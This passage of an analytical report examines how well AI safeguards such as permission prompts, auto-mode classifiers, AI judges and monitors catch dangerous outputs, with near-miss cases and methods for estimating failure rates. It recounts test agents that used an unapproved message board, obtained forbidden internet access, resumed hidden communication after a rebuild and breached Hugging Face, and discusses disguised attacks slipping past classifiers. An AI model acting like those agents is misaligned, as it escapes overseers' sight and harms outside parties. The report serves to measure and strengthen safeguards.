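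Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they are evidently able to say no to it. But a programmer may reject a good plan because they prefer a different one, while a simple command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, rarely has an alternative. The two rates therefore aren't comparable measures of attention.

People reject 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. In the seeded test, after 50 prompts, testers rejected about 5% of the clearly dangerous ones. The populations differ and the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tired reviewer is hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one.

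Many users have also removed the approval step. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some time turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the study of agents and users' files, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that nobody had reviewed because the user had approved everything in advance. No approval step can stop a dangerous command in such a session, so if the command does no harm, the reason is either another safeguard or luck.

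### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

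Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real work, unlike those in the tester study. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Twenty-four harmful sessions are 6.3% of 381 flagged sessions but would be 2.4% of 1,000. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because a denial drew attention to them, the auto mode figure would fall without anyone being safer. A rate per thousand sessions in each mode, flagged or not, would avoid this problem. The comparison supports the tester study but would be weak evidence on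 its own.

### Denials in a tenth of one company's sessions

The payroll company Gusto found that auto mode issued a denial in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without getting in the way of legitimate tasks.

False alarms alone could produce the same figure. In March 2026, Anthropic published a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the classifier, measured on 10,000 actions by its own employees. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a session contains at least one is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, where n is the number of actions the classifier checks.

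| Checked actions in a session | Sessions with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 26 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 33% |

With about 26 checked actions per session, a tenth of the sessions would include a denial even if no agent at Gusto had ever attempted anything dangerous. A count that high is plausible for a tool that can work for hours, although many of its actions, such as reading files, never reach the classifier.

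The 0.4% figure came from an earlier version and another company's work, so it may not apply to Gusto. If Gusto's sessions average 100 checked actions, denials in only 10% of sessions would mean that the classifier's false-positive rate there is about 0.1% or lower. This would be a good result, but it would be evidence that the classifier rarely interrupts people, not that it stops dangerous commands. False alarms were so common on the ambiguous tasks Ji and colleagues devised that one action of that kind in every three sessions would be enough to produce Gusto's 10%.

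Gusto engineer Chad Kunsman says that the classifier has rarely stopped him, and that when it did, the agent was drifting from what he had asked. His account is better evidence than the count of denials because he looked at what the agent was doing. Gusto could add to this evidence by having someone who knows the systems judge 100 of the denied commands.

Some denials involve no judgment of the command. Under Anthropic's current design, the software denies an action if the server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. That is a sensible precaution, but such a denial shouldn't count as a catch. Several denials in one session can also come from one problem, as an agent tries different ways to do the same thing.

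A block that a user later overturned was not necessarily a false alarm. In Anthropic's study, people approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so approval is weak evidence that a command was safe.

### What a person's catch proves

In the invented case of the agent that tried to delete a customer database, the engineer on duty refused the command. This counts as an intercepted event so long as the engineer really reads each command. The tester study suggests that roughly six out of seven other reviewers would have clicked approve, if the testers are typical. The approval step was designed to stop commands like this one, but it would probably not do so again.

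The catch still belongs in the record as an intercepted event, like the block on the nerve-agent answer that barely crossed the classifier's threshold, but it is weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable. When a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts happens to look at the right one, the result is close to luck even though a safeguard produced it.

Some catches by people deserve more credit. Kunsman turns auto mode off when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. A person who has chosen to watch a few dangerous operations probably catches more than one answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, although the tester study did not measure the difference. People also stop agents without any prompt, and a count of refused prompts leaves these catches out. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said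 they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes usage data in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often.

A company could tell the stronger catches from the weaker ones by logging how many prompts the person had already answered in that session, how long the prompt was on the screen, and whether the person gave a reason for refusing. It would also have to plant dangerous commands occasionally.

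Until then, a refused command is better read as a warning. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 910 dangerous commands and refused 143, or more than six approvals for each refusal. After 50 prompts, the ratio was about 19 to one. If a company's programmers behave like the testers, the company should expect about six approved dangerous commands for every one refused.

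## AI errors that did no harm although nothing stopped them

A chatbot's dangerous answer does no harm until a person acts on it, whereas an agent's dangerous command does its damage as soon as it runs. If the answer gets past every check and nobody uses it, the event is luck-averted, as in the imaginary case of the man who asked about painkillers and had a hot bath instead. Real cases are hard to find because usually nobody notices them.

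### A recipe for poison gas

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched the Savey Meal-bot, a web tool that turned leftovers into recipes. The NZ Herald reported that when Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered only water, bleach and ammonia, the tool gave him a recipe for an "aromatic water mix". The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* and other news reports said the mixture would give off chlorine gas, while SBS said the gas would be chloramine, which is also toxic.

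Hehir was never in much danger, since he was trying out the bot and knew what he had typed. His request was closer to a seeded test than to a lucky escape, and it showed that the bot had no working check on ingredients. Luck mattered more for the other visitors. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023) reports that the bot had received 144,000 visits and created about 88,300 different recipes by the time the supermarket retired it in March 2025. Someone would have to read them all to know how many others were unsafe.

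A spokesman blamed a "small minority" for using the supermarket's AI meal planner inappropriately, but Next Nature's *AI meal planner suggests humans to cook with human flesh and bleach* reports that the supermarket also restricted the planner to edible ingredients and added a warning. The restriction guards against bleach, but it wouldn't stop a recipe that undercooks red kidney beans, which are edible but poisonous unless fully cooked. A cook might not recognize that recipe as dangerous, and people would be unlikely to post it as a joke.

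### Software packages that do not exist

Chatbots that write code sometimes give instructions to install a package (ready-made code from a public registry) that doesn't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the programmer tries something else, but if an attacker has registered it, the same instruction installs the attacker's code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist at the time. The models invented 2,282 names, and within about six months somebody had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. One of the 25 contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to keep attackers out.

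So luck prevented harm from nearly every name, but the risk is concentrated in a few. The five models had 104 invented names in common. These are under 5% of all the invented names but account for 42% of the mentions of nonexistent packages (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered a few dozen of them could reach users of several companies' models at once.

Deliberate safeguards prevent some of the harm. Four of the 104 names fall under a prefix that belongs to an organization, so no outsider can register them. The registry for Python packages bans some names, and its rules left only 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of Churilov's list open to outsiders. Where no rule reserves a name, the programmer is safe only because no attacker has registered it yet.

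Churilov's list was public by mistake from April to November 2026, so it was possible to check whether attackers used it. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while somebody registered two of 101 similar names that stayed private. This is mildly reassuring, but the study was too small to detect a rise from about 1% unless the rate reached about 10%.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested coding models that run on a programmer's own computer, gives a more worrying figure. Of the 179 package recommendations it flagged as invented, counting repeats of the same name, about half used names that already existed on the Python registry. But it also flagged existing packages whose registry details looked suspicious, and at least one of these appears to be Mozilla's. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it, so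 the two figures aren't comparable.

### A man who acted on the answer

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who decided to cut chloride out of his diet after reading about the harms of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

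The doctors never had the patient's chat log, so nobody knows exactly what answer he got from ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for other purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer was dangerous only for someone who meant to eat bromide.

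Other people may well have received a similar answer and not acted on it. Their conversations could look just like his in OpenAI's records and would be equally good evidence that ChatGPT lacked a check.

### How often people follow a chatbot's advice

The share of people who ignore a chatbot's advice is a rough measure of how often luck prevents harm. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The share was still over 60% for high-stakes advice, which was harder to reverse, more consequential or more time-consuming.

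These are self-reports, and participants may have wanted to please the researchers. Even in the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some of that advice must have been as minor as trying a new hobby.

The trial can't show how many people would have followed harmful advice, because a second model checked every message and replaced those it judged harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and found that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. If they had followed it as often as others followed ordinary advice, about 13 to 17 would have acted on it. Avoiding harm would then have depended on luck, so these are 22 cases of harm averted by a safeguard, at worst a few of them serious.

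People do reject some wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested ASHAs, community health workers in India, on clear-cut scenarios. They followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. At that rate, about three people would take a lethal dose for every two who ignored it. When workers used a version of the chatbot whose interface slowed them down, they followed only 9.1% of its incorrect answers but still followed 90.5% of its correct ones. A company that deliberately slows users down has installed a safeguard, and this evidence suggests it could be effective.

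*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people don't learn to be more careful on their own. In its experiments, participants adjusted their trust only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already confident of the true answer. The man with back pain asked about the dose because he didn't know it, and he still didn't know the right dose after his bath.

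Advice does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it in a lottery. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change their choices. This is reasonable, since people know better than any adviser how generous they want to be, but they are less likely to know which salts are safe to eat.

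Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) is weaker evidence because it is a survey by a price-comparison company. It found that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice and 18% had acted on such advice without a second opinion, about two in five of those who asked.

Acting on bad advice doesn't always cause harm either. If 60% of people follow a dangerous diet tip and one in ten of them keeps it up long enough to fall ill, 6% come to harm and luck protects the other 94%. The man in the bromide case ate it for three months, and someone who stopped after one dinner would probably have been fine. With a lethal dose of painkillers, the chance that following the advice causes harm is much closer to 100%, so avoiding harm depends almost entirely on whether the person takes the pills.

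Companies sometimes rely on users to check an AI's answers. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the bromide case, pointed to terms of use that tell people not to treat answers as a "sole source of truth". This makes users responsible for checking, but those who lack the knowledge can't do it. By contrast, a hospital pharmacist who checks a prescription knows the usual doses.

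### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

More people handle a professional document. In the English extradition case *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), prosecutors cited two authorities that did not exist, and lawyers eventually found the error through a search. The High Court's judgment gives enough detail to distinguish the checks from luck.

Two people were appealing against extradition to Romania. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) argued that a House of Lords decision, *Pilecki v Poland*, settled the point against them, and cited the two invented cases as examples of courts still applying it.

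| When | Who could have found the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2025 | The CPS lawyer reviewing the document | Did not check it properly, by the CPS's own account |
| June 12, 2025 | The junior barrister preparing further submissions | Repeated both citations |
| September 18, 2025 | The judge who gave permission to appeal, working from the papers | Did not notice |
| By February 2, 2026 | A junior barrister for the prosecution | Could not find the cases and told the CPS |
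| By February 3, 2026 | The appellants' lawyers | Could not find the cases and told the CPS |

The hearing took place on February 10. Lawyers caught the error mostly through a check rather than by luck. Lawyers on opposite sides separately searched for the cases within days of each other, and they would probably do so again, because looking up the authorities that will come up at a hearing is part of their job. The appellants' lawyers would also have exposed the error even if the prosecution's barrister had missed it or kept quiet.

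Chance played a larger part earlier. The CPS lawyer's review was designed as a check but failed. The permission stage was not meant to find invented citations, and the judge let them through. If the judge had refused permission, there might have been no hearing to prepare for, and the false citations, which had already been in the file for eight months, could have stayed there as part of the case against the appellants.

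It was also lucky that the invented cases supported a correct argument. The judge held that *Pilecki* was binding and dismissed the appeals without relying on the invented cases, so they probably wouldn't have changed the result even if nobody had noticed them. An invented case that supported a wrong argument would have been much more dangerous. The judge added a postscript about the episode partly because such an error might have had serious consequences in other circumstances.

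The record of who caught the error was wrong for three months. In March 2026 the CPS told the court that its own barristers had not noticed the error until the other side raised it, and the draft judgment repeated this. The CPS corrected the mistake in June. A reader of the first version would have concluded that the appellants' lawyers were the only safeguard against the error reaching the hearing, and would have underestimated the prosecution's own checks.

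### A repair that cleared a problem by accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The event ended in harm, but OpenAI's account lists no compromise of an outside system before July 9, and the agents had been communicating without permission since May. These are the main dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

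- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- **July 4 and 5.** Heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal software service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board.
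- **By July 8.** OpenAI had restarted the evaluations, and agents had set up a new message board.
- **July 9 to 13.** Agents compromised an application on Modal, a cloud service, and then parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face disclosed the breach, without knowing who was behind it.
- **July 19 to 21.** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

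On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The rebuild was a good repair for the faults the security team knew about, but it removed the messages on the message board only by luck, just as it was luck that a technician took the database server offline on the morning of the delete command. The rebuild did not remove whatever had led the agents to write the messages, so the agents started writing again within days. The leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or why the agents' communication mattered, so they had no reason to make sure it had stopped for good.

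This might have gone differently if someone had recorded the May sighting as "still happening, nothing has stopped it" and the record had reached the people who decided to restart the evaluations. After the rebuild, someone should have updated the entry to note that the messages were gone by accident. Marking it only "resolved" would have been worse than having no entry.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Waymo made the same kind of claim when it simulated what a car would have done without its driver. But OpenAI's estimate may be too favorable, since the company says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this behavior. Waymo's engineers deliberately used the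 old software to avoid this problem.

OpenAI now requires these monitors for evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The rule on restarts matters most for an event like the rebuild, because whoever approves the restart has to ask whether the problem was fixed or just stopped happening.

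### Why few of these events leave a record

When a dangerous answer gets through and nobody uses it, no safeguard has acted, so the company's records include it among the millions of fine answers. The user who ignored it has no injury to report and often doesn't know it was dangerous. A programmer whose installation failed, for example, saw an ordinary error message.

Errors that people correct can disappear too. The Apolitical article on the extradition case notes that a mistake in an AI draft can no longer be visible in the finished document. Its example is Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio and lets agencies keep the original draft for comparison with the final report.

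Public databases mostly contain events that reached the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they therefore miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The bleach recipe spread because it was funny, and the invented citations have an entry in the AI Incident Database because they appeared in a published judgment. The entry lists the appellants among those harmed, although the citations had no effect on their case.

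According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's database held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. By contrast, 97% of the errors in the US collection of drug errors from 2000 did no harm. The two collections can't be compared closely, because hazards also include general warnings about a system and both depend on what people choose to report. Still, it would be surprising if most AI errors caused harm, so the database is probably missing most of the harmless ones.

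Looking for such errors works better than waiting for reports. Churilov found 2,282 invented package names by asking the models questions. The registries could also count attempts to install names that don't exist. Each attempt did no harm only because no attacker had registered the name, though many will be typing mistakes rather than AI errors.

An AI company could also have doctors read a random sample of its chatbot's health answers and record the dangerous ones, whatever the user did next. A random sample would rarely include a request about weapons, but bad health advice seems to be more common. At the rate in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 10,000 messages would contain about nine potentially harmful ones. Newer models may do better, but even at a tenth of that rate the doctors would find about one in 10,000.

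## Estimating how often a safeguard fails from the record of challenges

An AI company can estimate how often its safeguards fail by counting the dangerous outputs they stopped together with those it has found that got through but that nobody acted on. Every output in either group counts as a challenge to the safeguards, and each one where only luck averted harm also counts as a failure.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 dangerous answers in a year. The classifier blocks 990 of them, and the other ten reach users, who do nothing with them. If the company keeps a single list, it will report 1,000 near misses and no harm. If it lists the blocked answers separately from the ones that reached users, it will report that the classifier failed in ten of 1,000 challenges, a failure rate of 1%.

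A year without harm is weak evidence that such a classifier is reliable. If users act on 5% of leaked answers, ten leaks do no harm about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the chatbot then attracted users who acted on half of them, ten leaks would do no harm only about one time in 1,000, even though the classifier would be equally reliable.

### How precise the estimate is

With the same classifier and a little more or less luck, the ten failures could easily have been seven or 14. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the count reasonably well. For ten failures in 1,000 challenges, it takes two steps:

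1. Assume higher and higher failure rates until ten or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. This gives the top of the interval, 1.8%.
2. Assume lower and lower failure rates until ten or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. This gives the bottom, 0.5%.

For f failures in n challenges, a spreadsheet finds the top with BETA.INV(0.975, f+1, n−f) and the bottom with BETA.INV(0.025, f, n−f+1).

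Even if the classifier had blocked all 1,000 answers, its true failure rate could be above zero. A safeguard with failure rate p stops n challenges in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). With no failures in 1,000 challenges, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 challenges without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

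Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but advises first checking how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for side effects.

### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a safeguard before they count anything. In a Bayesian update, they state that prior belief as a probability distribution and revise it with the data. For failure rates, they can write the belief as a number of imaginary earlier challenges, which makes the arithmetic easy:

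estimate = (imaginary failures + real failures) ÷ (imaginary challenges + real challenges)

| Prior belief | Estimate before any data | After 10 failures in 1,000 | After no failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none: 1 failure in 2 challenges | 50% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| Some testing: 1 failure in 50 | 2% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Great confidence: 1 failure in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The weaker priors hardly affect the result, but with the confident prior, the estimate after ten failures is still only a tenth of the observed rate. A sensible engineer would conclude that the confident prior was wrong.

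Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this kind of reasoning to show how little a clean record proves. If someone starts with no particular belief and sees n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as calculated in the first row of the table. A classifier that has stopped 1,000 answers out of 1,000 therefore has about a 99.9% chance of stopping the next one. But it has only about a 50% chance of stopping all of the next 1,000, and about a 1% chance of stopping all of the next 100,000.

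Littlewood and Strigini were considering software such as flight controls, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Without a strong prior belief, an engineer would need to see the software run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of running another billion without failure. They found no good way around this. A record of success with similar products helps a little, but that record is also short.

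Almost 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself mattered more, including whether it correctly identified software failures. Testing AI safeguards has the same problem. A company can run a million synthetic attacks on a classifier overnight, but it usually needs another model to judge which answers were harmful. If that model overlooks 1% of the harmful answers, or wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, running more attacks won't correct the resulting error in the estimated failure rate.

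Engineers can also avoid stating a full prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method that updates every prior consistent with what the engineer is willing to claim and reports the worst result. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a classifier misses at most one dangerous answer in 1,000, and claims nothing more. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the classifier misses every dangerous answer, so the chance of missing the next one is about 10%. After 1,000 challenges without a failure, the worst-case chance is just over 0.1%. Further challenges without a failure barely lower it, because the engineer never ruled out that the miss rate is exactly one in 1,000.

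### Anthropic's 52 dangerous commands

When Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent in 2026, it published the classifier's error rates on three sets of commands. The intervals below come from the two-step method.

| Commands | Number | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangerous commands | 52 | About 9 let through | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 57 let through | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
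| Ordinary commands from employees | 10,000 | 40 blocked | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

Anthropic has measured the classifier's false-positive rate precisely, but its miss rate on real dangerous commands could be anywhere from about one in 12 to nearly one in three. The estimate is 17%, which Anthropic rightly calls "the honest number". The test set of real commands is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice. The miss rate for synthetic leaks has a narrower interval, but it covers only one kind of danger.

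The count of nine is approximate. Anthropic reports that the classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the same 52 commands, which is not a whole number of commands, so the published rates may be averages over several runs.

The true miss rate may be higher, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on these 52 commands and also used them to decide which parts of a session the classifier should read. A safeguard usually does better on the cases its designers used to adjust it than on new ones.

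The other reason is that Anthropic took the commands from sessions in which an employee had refused the command or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous commands that nobody noticed, and a command that looks innocent to a person may look innocent to a classifier too. If there were 52 more commands that nobody noticed and the classifier missed half of them, its overall miss rate would be 34%, which is outside the interval.

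### Failures and challenges missing from the record

The classifier logs every answer it blocks, but a leak is recorded only if somebody notices it. Suppose people notice one leak in five. The ten known leaks in the chatbot example would then imply 50 leaks in 1,040 challenges, a failure rate of 4.8%. The interval of 0.5% to 1.8% covers only chance variation in the count, not unnoticed leaks, so collecting ten times as much of the same data would only narrow the interval around the same wrong number.

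Sometimes an entire stream of challenges is missing from the record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

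Anthropic later had a model read every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from other use. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The 30 clean transcripts are fairly reassuring, but they are consistent with as many as 34 concerning ones among the 378. Those would matter, since Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer. It would also help to know how often the model failed to flag a dangerous transcript.

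Chemical engineers include the time a device is out of action in its probability of failure on demand. By that standard, a classifier that doesn't run on 5% of dangerous requests and misses 1% of the rest fails on about 6% of challenges. A failure rate calculated only from the traffic the classifier checks would be 1%.

### Challenges that differ

The two-step interval assumes that every challenge has the same chance of getting through and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies software reliability methods to AI models and warns that both assumptions often fail. Reliability depends on the operational profile, meaning which demands occur in real use and how often.

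Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the easier set, the model will get about 16% of them wrong. If only 20% do, it will get about 38% wrong.

The same can happen to a classifier. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 dangerous answers were blunt and one got through, while the other 50 were disguised and nine got through. The overall failure rate is 1%, but it is 0.1% for blunt answers and 18% for disguised ones. If half of next year's 1,000 are disguised, about 90 will get through instead of ten.

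Attackers make such a change likely because they abandon methods that fail. They can also try repeatedly, and if a classifier misses 1% of attempts at random, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Misses are not really random, though, since someone who finds a disguise that works will use it again.

Suppose the 1,000 dangerous answers went to 20 attackers who made 50 attempts each, and all ten leaks went to one person who had found such a disguise. The estimated share of attackers who succeed is then one in 20, or 5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 25%. Zhao notes that in ordinary use, too, 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

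The company should count attempts, accounts and distinct methods of attack separately, and calculate a failure rate for each type of request. The uncertainty intervals for some types will be very wide, but this is better than a narrow interval around an average that changes with the mix of users.

### When the model changes

A count of failures applies to the version of the safeguard that was challenged. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards. AI companies change their models every few months, and an update can make a safeguard worse.

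Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI judges on 560 dangerous agent commands and 379 harmless ones. The results for three runs with Anthropic's Sonnet models differ widely:

| Judge | Dangerous commands missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Sonnet 4.6, early run | 38 (7%) | 6 (2%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, version fixed on every call | 21 (4%) | 76 (20%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 95 (17%) | 4 (1%) |

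The newer model missed far more than the older one. The early run used somewhat different instructions, which may explain part of the gap between the two Sonnet 4.6 runs. Yang requested Opus 5 as another judge but found that the older Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches. In most of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied.

A company should start a new count whenever the version changes, but it can use the old count as a prior with less weight, for example by treating last year's ten failures in 1,000 as one failure in 100. How much weight to give the old count is a judgment, and a company that has replaced the whole model should give it very little.

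### Safeguards that miss the same things

Two safeguards that tend to miss the same cases, like OpenAI's checks on cybersecurity requests and answers, together let through more cases than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

Yang found that two AI judges, which each missed 10.5% of 560 commands, both missed the same 29 commands, or 5.2%. Multiplying their individual miss rates gives only 1.1%. Yang also paired a judge that missed 10.5% with a list of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair together missed only seven commands, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% obtained by multiplying their rates.

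Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the judge combined with the rules to about two.

Two safeguards can miss the same commands even if neither copies the other. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than independent ones would have. One reason is that some inputs are harder for every version. Suppose two judges always catch the easy 80% of dangerous commands, and each independently catches half of the hard 20%. Each judge misses 10% of all dangerous commands, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of the total. This is close to what Yang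 found, but Yang's data aren't enough to determine how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Estimates of that share run from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured.

A more accurate safeguard may therefore not improve the combined system. Yang extended the rule list with patterns for cloud services, which cut its misses by 20%. But the AI judges, between them, were already catching every command the list newly caught, so the combined system let through exactly as many as before.

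Using different kinds of safeguard helps, but it isn't sufficient either. The rule list missed 46 of 87 dangerous commands in a set it wasn't designed for. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the same trade-off: AI monitors share the reliability problems of the agents they supervise, while fixed rules are more predictable but cover few new kinds of failure.

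*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) extends the question to methods of making AI systems safe in general. It argues for using several methods because no single one is reliable enough, so it matters whether they tend to fail together. A company can find out by running all its safeguards on the same dangerous cases and counting the cases that get past all of them.

The count also depends on what happens to commands that a safeguard passes to a person. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous commands to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. If the reviewers refused only 14% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the true miss rate would be close to 9%.

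### Planted tests and random audits

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organizations record how many false positives and false negatives their monitoring produces. False negatives are harder to count because a company can record only those it discovers by some other means. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that measuring them requires either cases with known answers or an independently judged sample.

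In a seeded test, a company plants dangerous requests, so it knows which ones the classifier should block and can detect every miss. If it plants 300 and the classifier blocks them all, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the miss rate for requests of that kind.

Planting requests can also help when difficult ones are rare. In the chatbot example, nine of 50 disguised answers got through, which gives an interval of 9% to 31%. If the company plants 500 disguised requests and 90 get through, the interval narrows to 15% to 22%. The company then weights each type of request by how often it occurs in real use, since a simple average of the planted ones would exaggerate the overall failure rate. Zhao describes this method, called importance sampling, as a way to find faults and measure reliability with the same tests.

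The results apply to real use only if the planted requests resemble real ones. Anthropic warned that the 7% miss rate in Apollo Research's test was not the rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. Apollo had also held back some attacks. Of these, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The held-back attacks were needed to tell whether the classifier had improved or had only been fitted to known attacks.

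A random audit of allowed traffic avoids the problem of realism, because the cases are real. *MCPHunt* (2026), a test of whether AI agents leak data between services, includes an audit of its own leak detector. The detector looks for exact copies of secret text, so it would miss a paraphrase. The researchers randomly drew 150 of the 698 records in which an agent had read sensitive data and the detector had found nothing, then had a model read everything the agent had sent out in each one. If such a sample turned up no leaks, up to 2% of the records could still contain one, by the rule of three.

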